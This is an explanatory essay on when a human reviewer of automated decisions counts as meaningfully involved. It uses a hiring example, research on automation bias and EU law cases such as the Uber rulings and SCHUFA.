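# Testing a human in the loop by asking whether the human could have changed the outcome

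## What is a human in the loop, and why does it matter whether the person counts?

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in a decision that a computer system would otherwise make alone. The phrase started in computer science, where it meant people who correct a machine-learning model during training. Lawyers and regulators now use it for a person who stands between a finished system that makes or suggests decisions, such as those about loans, jobs, welfare payments or police custody, and the individual affected. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of the law on such arrangements, uses the term for an individual who has a part in a particular algorithmic decision.

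That definition leaves out many people who shape what a system does, such as the engineers who built it. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, argues for including anyone who significantly influences the quality of the decisions, from design onwards. This broader definition is probably right for understanding how a lender works. The legal question is narrower because it concerns who took part in the decision about a particular applicant, and a designer who finished work a year before she applied took no part in it.

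In looser arrangements, a person "on the loop" watches a system and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval of every case as the strongest form of control, but warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises.

### From data to outcome

A semi-automated decision starts with data about a person. The system uses the data to compute an *output*, which may be a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a complete decision. A person, the *reviewer*, then accepts or changes the output, and the result takes effect. The reviewer usually sees the output on a screen with some of the underlying data.

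In a hypothetical example, a company receives 1,000 applications for a job, and a hiring tool recommends rejecting 800. The company's rules require a manager to approve each rejection before it goes out, so all 800 go to her. She approves 792 and reverses 8, which leaves 208 applicants under consideration.

Either a careful manager or a hurried one could have produced those figures. The careful manager reads each application against the job description and agrees with the tool 792 times. At two minutes per application, this takes her nearly 27 hours. The hurried manager scrolls down the list, reverses eight rejections because the names catch her eye, and approves the rest in bulk before lunch. The careful manager exercises *independent judgement*, meaning that she forms her own view from the evidence instead of simply adopting the tool's output. The hurried manager is only a *nominal presence*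 in the other 792 rejections, meaning that she takes part on paper or by a click without weighing the case.

Real hiring can look much like this. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes one employer whose tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice he concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before he rejects them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one. The same manager can therefore count as a decision-maker for one candidate and not for another. Asking whether the process as a whole has a human in it is too coarse, and in the invented example the answer could differ across the 800.

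When a reviewer is present in name only, the organisation has often left them little choice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019, many employees processed debt notices without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

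### Automation bias

A reviewer who has the time to look at every case and permission to overrule the system may still accept its output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called *automation bias*. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and the experienced ones were susceptible too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts that aviation researchers had seen something similar by 1999. Flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

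An explanation can make a system's bad output more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment, which the EDPS also cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Their accuracy dropped when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

All of these people were more than nominally present in the sense above. The radiologists, for example, were looking at the images. Automation bias therefore makes it hard to separate reviewers who simply approve the output from those who think about it, since someone can think hard and still rely mostly on the output. Part of the difficulty comes from the job itself, because an organisation usually installs a system expecting it to do better than its staff, and then asks the staff to catch the system's mistakes. A reviewer who feels less expert than the software, or who fears blame if she overrides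 it and it proves right, has good reasons to go along with it.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in a report of September 2026, wanted the reviewer to have enough information and independence to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, a commentary on that report, adds that she also needs permission and practical power to act on her view in the time available. The word "simply" matters because nearly anyone who sees a score before reading a file will read the file a little differently. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can redistribute attention, confidence and responsibility even while the human operator stays responsible for the final decision. Some influence is the purpose of giving her the output, but at some point it becomes so great that the judgement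 is no longer hers, and no one has drawn that line very precisely.

If the hiring tool is good, a manager with excellent judgement will approve most of what it recommends, so agreement is not in itself a sign of bias.

### What the organisation gains if the person counts

Several legal regimes treat a decision differently depending on whether a person took a real part in it. The main European example, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Its British counterpart, Article 22A of the UK GDPR, applies depending on whether there was "meaningful human involvement". If the manager counts as a human in the loop, the 792 rejections fall outside these provisions, though ordinary data protection law still applies. If she does not, the company needs a legal ground for deciding this way and owes the applicants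 safeguards. Crootof and colleagues note that under the EU rule these include at least the rights to human intervention, to object and to put one's own view. The company may also be barred from making some kinds of decision this way. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance from March 2026 on automated decision-making, explains that an organisation may not use sensitive data such as health records in solely automated decisions unless it meets one of a short list of conditions.

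If the hurried manager's click is enough to take a rejection outside the rules, the result can be perverse for the applicant. Nobody has weighed the application, and the applicant has also lost the right, under these provisions, to ask for someone to weigh it.

A manager who really reads 800 applications spends nearly 27 hours of the labour that the tool was supposed to save, while one who just clicks spends perhaps one. If both qualify the company for the same exemption, it has little commercial reason to pay for the reading. Crootof and colleagues call this regulatory arbitrage, the use of a human to avoid more onerous rules, and it also happens outside data protection. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some medical software from the definition of a medical device, and so from costly approval by the Food and Drug Administration, if a health professional can independently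 review the basis for its recommendations. Duke University's team worked closely with officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch, its system for warning of sepsis, qualified as this kind of decision support. That was not improper, but the exemption depends on what the developer intends the professional to do, and a hospital could in practice use the software with little review.

Züger and colleagues report that Article 22 has already led organisations to include humans pro forma in increasingly automated processes. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that in Britain a formal human presence may be enough to avoid the safeguards, even where the decision is automated in substance. Regulators reject that reading, and the ICO says explicitly that a rubber stamp does not count. But their position removes the incentive to add a token human only if somebody can tell a rubber stamp from a review. An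 employer who expects nobody to check has as much reason as before to add one.

Most organisations with only a nominal human in the loop are probably acting in good faith. Most of the employers the ICO examined sincerely described their tools as decision support, because hiring managers had to look at a dashboard and select candidates by hand. But the evidence suggested to the ICO that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions, and they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when applications piled up. Human review can become nominal simply because an organisation receives more applications than it planned for.

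### What the person is there for

So far, "counting" has meant counting for the purposes of a legal exemption. The exemption rests on some idea of what good the person does, but lawmakers rarely spell it out. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles the person can play, and one person can fill several. Their descriptions also show how much power over the outcome each role requires.

| Role | What the person does | Need for power over the outcome |
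|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, allows for unusual circumstances, counters bias | Essential |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | Essential in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | None, but needs insight into how the system reached it |
| Dignitary | Shows respect for the person affected | Disputed |
| Accountability | Carries responsibility or liability | Essential if the blame is to be fair |
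| Stand-in | Serves as proof that the organisation has done something | None |
| Friction | Slows the process down | None |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human job in existence | None |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | None |

Catching errors is the most familiar purpose of having a human in the loop. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud and, for a time, to charge people and begin seizing their tax refunds and wages with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of those fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of the findings a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what the reviewers added. But even if the reviewers accounted for all of it, they left a very high error rate, so a person can count and the decisions can still be bad.

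A human in the loop may also show respect for the person affected, even without changing the outcome. On one view, letting a machine settle something important about someone reduces her to her data, and a human decision-maker avoids this by being human. On a more modest view, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human helps because she can take in individual context or give the applicant a hearing. Suppose the careful manager read a rejected applicant's file from start to finish, but the applicant plainly lacked a licence that the job required. No fair reader would have reversed the rejection, so the reading made no difference to the result. Somebody did consider her, though, and if the law is meant to protect that, a test that looks only for changed outcomes will miss it.

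The test fits questions of responsibility much better. It is reasonable to hold the manager responsible if she had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, she is what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". She takes the blame and protects the system and the people who designed or bought it, much as a car's crumple zone is crushed to protect the driver. An organisation that wants someone to blame may even prefer a reviewer who cannot change the outcome.

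No single test is likely to suit all of these purposes. Under the test that has attracted attention, a human counts as having taken part in a decision only if that human could have changed the outcome. This test does at least address correction and responsibility, the two purposes for which the human's power matters most.

The test is hard to apply to the invented company because "could" can mean several things. The software let the manager reverse any of the 800 rejections, but she may not have had time to find the ones she should have reversed, and she may have trusted the tool so much that she would have approved even a plainly mistaken one. Even with an agreed meaning, it would be hard to establish whether she could have changed an outcome, because the test concerns something that did not happen and the 792 approvals look exactly alike in the company's records.

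## What does it mean to say that the human could have changed the outcome?

The manager in the hiring example approved 792 rejections. The claim that she could have changed a given rejection has at least five readings, depending on what one imagines being different and what one holds fixed. A manager can satisfy one reading while failing the other four.

### Five readings

The weakest reading requires only *formal power*, meaning that the rules and the software allowed the human to change the outcome. The manager had this power over every rejection, because the company had authorised her to reverse rejections and the button for doing so worked.

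*Practical ability* requires that she also had the time, information, competence and freedom from penalty to alter the outcome. Altering the outcome should mean finding a rejection that deserved reversing, and then reversing it. If reversing any rejection counted, practical ability would add almost nothing to formal power, because anyone can reverse one in a second by pressing the button at random.

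A reviewer is *responsive* if she would have changed the outcome had the output been wrong, not merely if she could have. A manager who has plenty of time but trusts the tool too much has the ability to change the outcome but isn't responsive.

*Actual override* drops the hypothetical and asks whether she did change the outcome.

*Independence* means that she would have reached a view without the output. The comparison has to keep her working conditions the same. If the tool had broken down, the hurried manager would presumably have set aside a few days and read the files, but that would have been a different process. She spent about an hour on 800 applications, or 4.5 seconds on each, so the useful question is what view she would have formed in 4.5 seconds with the recommendation hidden.

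| Reading | Question about one approved rejection | Hurried manager | Careful manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal power | Did the rules and the software let her reverse it? | Yes | Yes |
| Practical ability | Did she have the means to spot a mistake and correct it? | No | Yes |
| Responsiveness | Would she have reversed it had the tool been wrong? | No | Probably |
| Actual override | Did she reverse it? | No | No |
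| Independence | Would she have reached a view without the recommendation? | No | Yes |

Neither a test of formal power alone nor a test that requires an actual override can distinguish the two managers. Under the override test, the careful manager also gets no credit for reading 792 files, which is hard to accept unless agreement can never count as influence.

An override doesn't prove responsiveness. The hurried manager reversed eight rejections because the names caught her eye, and the tool may have been right about all eight. Similarly, an adviser at a German bank told Züger and colleagues about credit staff who turn down a customer the adviser considers sound because the bank once had a default in the same line of business. A reviewer can also be independent without having any power, like a trainee who reads every file and writes thoughtful comments that nobody acts on.

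### What practical ability takes

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write that a person needs causal power over a system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role to oversee the system effectively. The first three correspond roughly to practical ability, and they argue that these three together suffice for moral responsibility. Fitting intentions help turn ability into responsiveness, since a manager who could catch mistakes may not care to.

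Self-control covers more than willpower. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, that person lacks the self-control to do it, and this could easily describe a conscientious manager on her six-hundredth application. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. A pseudo-option fails even the formal-power reading, so an auditor has to test the button rather than rely on the manual.

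A person can have the formal power to change an outcome but little practical ability to do so. In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel, free to brake or steer at any moment. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, recount that the car had driven itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the operator to do, and gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before the impact, about the length of human reaction time. The operator had also been looking down for some six seconds, so the late warning doesn't fully explain the crash, but it came too late for anyone relying on it alone to do much.

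Office decisions rarely depend on fractions of a second, and the study of German consumer lending by Züger and colleagues better shows what matters in them. After a roundtable with 13 experts, they interviewed 19 people, ten from lenders and nine from outside bodies such as debt counselling services and the financial regulator. The banks' systems show front-desk advisers a green, red or yellow light for each application. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, and the adviser then contacts a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system.

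The study lists fourteen factors that influence how well advisers and analysts decide. It doesn't claim that any of them is strictly necessary, but they describe fairly well what a reviewer needs before she can change an outcome for a good reason.

| What the reviewer needs | Factors in the lending study |
|---|---|
| Room to decide | How far the analyst may reassess a case afresh; whether the system passes doubtful and special cases to a person |
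| Information | Direct contact with the applicant; the quality of the data; the transparency of the system and the design of its interface; the complexity of the decision |
| Competence | Understanding of what the system can and cannot do; experience; whether the system follows fixed rules or a statistical model; whether its supervisors know enough to check it |
| Freedom from penalty | What bonuses and promotions reward; how the bank treats staff who make mistakes |
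| Confidence to disagree | How staff see their own profession; whether the bank documents and corrects the system's mistakes |

An outsider could easily miss some of these. Some staff referred to a set of fixed rules as "AI" and overestimated what it could do, which may make them slower to challenge it. An employee who faces serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. The form can also leave out the fact that matters. One adviser described a man who had taken severance pay to cover the ten months until his pension began. No rating system had a place for this, and he appeared in the data as having no income, so a person had to assess the case.

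The list doesn't include time as a separate item, though it does include a shortage of skilled staff among the outside pressures. Time may be missing because of the setting, since a bank can spend longer on a loan than an employer can on each of 800 applications. The evidence is interview testimony, much of it from people who value their own expertise, so it supports the list better than it would support any ranking of the items.

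### What a record can contain

Some simple notation helps to separate override from independence. For a single case:

- M is the machine-only outcome: what would have happened had the company applied the output without a reviewer.
- H is the unaided outcome: what the reviewer would have decided without seeing the output.
- F(m) is the final outcome when the output is m.

Override means that F(m) differs from M, and machine influence means that F(m) differs from H. When the tool recommends rejection and the only choices are to reject or keep the applicant, four patterns are possible.

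| M | H | F | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Reject | Reject | She agreed with the tool, which made no difference to the result |
| Reject | Keep | Reject | She would have kept the applicant but went along with the tool |
| Reject | Keep | Keep | She held to her own view and overrode the tool |
| Reject | Reject | Keep | She would have rejected the applicant by herself, but overrode the tool, perhaps because she distrusts it |

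Companies usually log the tool's recommendation and the final decision. These records show which rejections the manager overrode, but not whether she agreed with the tool or deferred to it when she followed its recommendation.

Once the reviewer has seen the output, nobody can observe what she would have decided without it. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), which models how people respond to AI advice, treats the independent judgement as observed only when the person commits to it before the recommendation appears; otherwise a researcher has to infer it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) recorded the independent judgement first in an experiment. Participants read a profile of someone, made a binary prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and decided again.

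An employer could build the same sequence into its software, and its records would contain something close to H. But this would change the process, because a manager who must enter a view first has to form one, even if hastily. The records wouldn't show how she decided before the change.

Researchers can also compare groups of similar cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) write A for the AI's recommendation (M here), D(0) for the human decision without it (H) and D(1) for the decision with it (F). They randomised whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a tool's recommendation on cash bail, so each case revealed only D(0) or D(1). In their interim data, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of the 943 cases where the judge hadn't seen it, and in about 25% of the 948 where the judge had.

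The gap of 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, suggests that the tool changed some decisions, but it doesn't show which ones. The gap is also a net figure, so if seeing the recommendation pushed some decisions away from it and a larger number towards it, the tool influenced more than 5.6% of cases.

M isn't always available either. The bail tool computes three risk scores, and a fixed formula combines them with other information, such as local resources, to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. Without that formula or some other cut-off, M would be undefined. Suppose the hiring tool gave each applicant only a score out of 100, and the manager rejected someone who scored 64. She overrode the tool if the cut-off is 60, but agreed with it if the cut-off is 70. An auditor who chooses the cut-off afterwards therefore also chooses the override rate. The German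 banks' yellow light has no M, because it is in effect a request for a human decision.

Responsiveness is harder to write down because it concerns a case that didn't occur. One test keeps the applicant's file the same and changes the tool's output, comparing the reviewer's decisions F(reject) and F(keep). If F(m) = m for every output m, the reviewer simply relays the output. Another test keeps the output the same and changes the file, asking whether the reviewer would have reversed the rejection of a well-qualified applicant. At the invented company, only the second test makes sense for the manager, because applicants the tool marks "keep" never reach her.

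### Gates and switches

The definition of M assumes that the output takes effect when the reviewer is absent. At the invented company it wouldn't, because a rejection that nobody has approved stays in the queue. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) base their classification of human involvement on this difference.

Baum and Laux define a person as "in" the loop if and only if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without her contribution. A person is "on" the loop if the process produces decisions by default without her, but she can intervene to prevent, modify or override one. A well-known scale of automation levels places a computer that acts if the human approves next to one that gives her limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux think the human's role differs in kind between these two steps.

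The hiring manager is a gate, since no rejection goes out until she approves it. If the company sent rejections at five o'clock unless she objected, she would be a switch, even if she read as many files as before. The label also depends on the process. One of the paper's examples is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. Similarly, the manager is a gate for rejections but plays no part when the tool keeps an applicant.

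These definitions describe a person's place in a whole process. Baum and Laux add a narrower notion for a single decision, under which a person is necessary for an outcome if her contribution was a necessary part of the chain that produced it. A gate is necessary for every outcome of the process, while a switch is necessary only for the outcomes her interventions shaped. Under the five o'clock rule, the manager would be necessary for the 8 reversals but not for the 792 rejections. Under the approval rule, she is necessary for all 800 results.

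This seems unfair to a manager under the five o'clock rule who reads all 792 files and rightly lets them go. Baum and Laux describe her situation as watchful non-intervention. They hold that her watching makes no causal difference to the decision at hand if the process doesn't need her endorsement, but that it still certifies the output and means she would have prevented a defective one. They think much of effective oversight consists of this. In terms of the five readings, she is responsive without overriding anything.

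If "could have changed the outcome" means only that no rejection would have gone out without the reviewer, any compulsory sign-off passes the test. The hurried manager passes every time, as would a clerk with orders to approve everything. The watchful manager under the five o'clock rule passes only when she intervenes. The test therefore ranks the watchful manager last, which is backwards if the aim is to catch mistakes. A company could also satisfy the test just by adding a button that someone has to press before a rejection goes out.

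The problem is that a necessity test compares what happened with a stalled process, whereas an override test compares it with M, the output applied automatically. The power to stall is useful where delay helps the person affected, as it might with a debt notice, but it is a poor guide to whether a human decided to reject a job applicant. Baum and Laux would not defend it as a guide to that, since they say their categories are descriptive. They also say that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop without providing oversight. An overseer in their sense must also be systematically prepared, and be in a position to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially.

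The paper treats independence as a separate matter, because two people in the same causal position can think quite differently. Its test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means. A judge may weigh a reoffending score alongside her own reasoning, and the two remain distinct. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay could not have formed the same judgement without it. The hiring manager passes the test easily, since she could in principle have read every file.

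Another of their examples is a problem for H. A clinician who works with an intensive-care warning system for long enough may come to see risk in the system's terms, even when she overrides it. If a hospital hid today's output from her and recorded her judgement, the record would show what she thinks without that output, but not what she would have thought had she never used the system.

### How many real questions does the machine ask?

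Chiodo and colleagues model human involvement using an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continues with the answer. Here the oracle is the human, who need not be right or even consistent. The program's possible runs form a tree that branches wherever the human could give different answers. A question is a *real query* if the tree branches there and at least two branches have different sets of possible outputs. The power to halt the machine doesn't count, because a halted run produces no output.

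They use the number of real queries to distinguish three set-ups, and illustrate them with a route planner for a driver.

| Set-up | Real queries | Counterpart in the theory | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the human can only let the machine finish or stop it | Total function: the result doesn't depend on the oracle | Offers one route, to take or leave |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, and the answer is the output | Many-one reduction: one question, at the very end | Offers several routes, and the driver picks |
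| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no limit set in advance | Turing reduction: questions throughout | Asks when, why and with whom the driver is travelling, and may end up suggesting the train |

This classification can disagree with that of Baum and Laux. Suppose the manager could only approve a rejection or leave it in the queue. Baum and Laux would still class her as a gate, and so in the loop. But the process could produce only one output, the rejection, so Chiodo and colleagues would class her as a trivial monitor. If she can also reverse the rejection, the process makes a real query to her and her role becomes an endpoint action. Their classification is closer to what an outcome test needs, and it also identifies reversals that have no effect. If a later filter removes everyone who scored below 50 whatever the manager decided, all the branches for a low-scoring applicant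 have the same outcome, so the query to her is not a real one.

Even so, a real query establishes little more than formal power. Chiodo and colleagues accept that a reviewer can slip back into trivial monitoring. In their example, a bank accepts every loan applicant above a certain credit score and rejects everyone below it, so a fixed rule decides every case. Calling this trivial monitoring seems right, but that judgment depends on how the bank behaves, because the tree of possible runs still forks. To detect the slip, one has to know how the bank would have answered in cases that didn't arise, so the test again depends on responsiveness.

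The paper recommends involved interaction partly because a reviewer is less likely to approve something without thinking when the question has no yes-or-no answer. This would probably help, though the paper concedes that a machine could ask pointless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, or ignore the answers to good ones.

The theory also leaves out human limits, as the paper acknowledges. Two set-ups can give the human the same choice in theory but differ enormously in how well she can use it. For example, a fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions is equivalent to a single list of 2^20, or 1,048,576, options. A driver can answer twenty questions in a few minutes, but she can't choose sensibly from a million routes.

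Checking which set-up a company has is difficult. The company can easily show that a human is present, and one reversal that took effect shows that her answer mattered once. Chiodo and colleagues argue that examples are not enough to show that the process always puts a real query to her, so someone has to analyse the whole computation. At the invented company, an auditor would have to trace what the software does with an application after the manager presses "reverse", which a log of her clicks doesn't show.

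## How does European Union law decide whether a human took the decision?

Since 1995, the EU rule has depended on whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing. Regulators and courts have had to work out how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. No EU statute explicitly says that the reviewer must have been able to change the outcome.

### From "solely" to "authority and competence"

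Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions had legal effects or significantly affected them. The processing had to evaluate something personal, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. In *Minding the Machine* (2001), the legal scholar Lee Bygrave argued that a decision is still solely automated if the person formally in charge of it exercises no real influence on the outcome. He rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would free a company from the rule as soon as an employee handled the file.

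Bygrave's test requires more than formal power, because a "reverse" button that the manager never thinks of using gives her no real influence. Which of the other four readings he adopts is less obvious. The word "exercise" suggests actual override, but responsiveness probably fits better, because the careful manager's review determined whether each rejection went out, even though nearly all did.

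The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018, and its Article 22 kept the word "solely". A company may fully automate a significant decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The article doesn't specify how much human involvement a decision needs to fall outside this rule.

The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that later became the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), filled this gap in guidelines last revised in February 2018. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a set of criteria from the Spanish authority, includes the key passage. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture and must be done by someone with "the authority and competence to change the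 decision", who should consider all the relevant data.

"Authority" is formal power, and "competence" is one part of practical ability. The passage doesn't mention time or freedom from penalty, which are also parts of practical ability. It also contains a second test, under which a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. This test depends on what the reviewer does over many cases rather than on what she is equipped to do. An experienced manager who approves everything unread has the authority and arguably the competence, but fails the second test. The regulators presumably meant a reviewer to pass both.

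Their example of a decision outside Article 22 also gives the human some independence from the system. The system produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a human reviews it and considers other factors before deciding. The hiring manager would fit this example if she weighed something the tool had not, such as an explanation for a gap in someone's employment. She would fit it less well if she read only the same data as the tool and agreed with it.

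### What the Spanish and Dutch authorities look for

Two national authorities have since set out what a reviewer needs. The Spanish criteria cover the reviewer's authority, training, independence, diligence and resources. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation draft of a tool from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), covers similar topics in chapters on people, technology, process and governance. Most of the examples in both describe reviewers who have, or appear to have, formal power but lack practical ability.

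| What the reviewer needs | Spanish example | Dutch example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A prison officer who carries out a parole decision can change neither the decision nor the risk prediction behind it | A manager sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has ever told her how to correct the system |
| Competence | Only a health professional in the right specialty can dispute an automated diagnosis with knowledge of the facts | Where no one person can master both the medicine and the algorithm, a team shares the review |
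| Information | The reviewer can see how the company collected the data and what the system left out | An algorithm marks a warehouse worker as underperforming for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dental appointment |
| Time | A reviewer with 100 reports of 100 pages each to check every day has to read 21 pages a minute | Content moderators have a few seconds for each post |
| Freedom from pressure | The organisation limits how many decisions she may dispute | A trainer warned staff at Poland's employment service not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves |

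The Spanish authority also considers when the review happens. A reviewer may have the necessary authority, training and information but still be too late to change the outcome that matters. For example, if a system stops a passenger from boarding a flight, a reviewer who sees the case the next morning can correct the record but can't put the passenger on that flight.

The Dutch draft goes beyond practical ability by requiring that the reviewer be allowed to overrule the algorithm and actually do so when necessary. This is close to responsiveness, and the authority suggests ways of checking it, such as planting wrong outputs among the real ones. The draft also pays more attention to how the software affects her judgement. A red risk score may suggest fraud before she has read anything, and an interface that offers only "yes" or "no" can rule out a tailored solution that she would once have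 found. If she has no room to judge which further factors are relevant, her assessment may not be meaningful enough, and the decision could still count as solely automated.

The Dutch authority also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. Instructions alone are unlikely to be enough, since experienced radiologists did poorly when the suggestions they were given were wrong.

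Neither document is binding like a statute, and the Dutch authority says its questions are not a checklist. It sets no minimum reading time or override rate, because the right figures depend on the decision. That is reasonable, but a company with a borderline process can't tell from the guidance whether its decisions count as taken by a human, only which changes would make its position safer.

### Uber and Ola before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal

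In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems signalled fraud. The drivers wanted Uber to explain how it had decided. The GDPR's access rules require a company to explain the logic involved when a decision is solely automated, so the court had to determine whether people had really taken part.

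Uber answered that specialist staff at its Kraków office had looked into the cases flagged for fraud before the company deactivated anyone. The court found that their involvement was not much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and nobody had given the drivers a chance to put their side.

The court's point about qualifications concerns competence, and its point about hearing the drivers concerns information. Neither concerns formal power. An employee who has only the system's data about a suspicious trip is unlikely to learn that the driver took a detour around a closed road. The court found that Uber had not shown enough to support its claim of real human involvement. It did not find that the staff would have approved any deactivation the system proposed. In practice, the need for evidence may matter more than the choice among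 the five readings, because a company that has a good process but can't describe its reviewers could lose the same way.

In the Ola case, the court also treated automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as solely automated decisions, so Article 22 can apply to decisions that are much less serious for a driver than losing the account.

### The 2026 fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, which DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) describes as the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision, which covers incidents between 2018 and 2022 and two practices:

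- **Suspected fraud.** Uber's systems temporarily deactivated a driver's account. According to a Reuters report that Euronext carried, the triggers included unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them.
- **Low customer ratings.** The systems deactivated the account temporarily or, if the ratings stayed low, permanently.

In both cases the driver lost the income from Uber during the deactivation. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

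*Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority CNIL, which worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The fine therefore shows how expensive it can be to have no reviewer. It does little to distinguish a good reviewer from a token one, because the authority, at least on its own account of the facts, had no Kraków team to assess.

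Uber disputes that account. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. An early article, The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This seems inconsistent with "never", although the wording may be the reporter's. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. According to the Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), Uber said it had dropped the policies in question years ago.

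Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. If the company produces evidence that people reviewed the permanent deactivations, the judges may have to decide whether that review was meaningful. The 2023 ruling suggests that they would want to know who the reviewers were and what information they had. Uber's statement that people reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud doesn't answer the complaint about temporary suspensions, because a driver who can't work on Friday and Saturday loses those days' earnings even if someone reopens the account on Monday.

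### SCHUFA and the influence of the score

All the tests so far examine the reviewer, but in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Article 22 without examining one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but wouldn't disclose how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

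The court disagreed in case C-634/21. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if that decision is based solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
2. The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
3. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically.
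4. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders draw strongly on the score, and that a poor one leads to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore already affected the applicant significantly.
5. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would fall into a gap. SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

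The score was therefore itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The reasoning did not depend on whether a loan officer had the authority, time or training to lend to the woman anyway.

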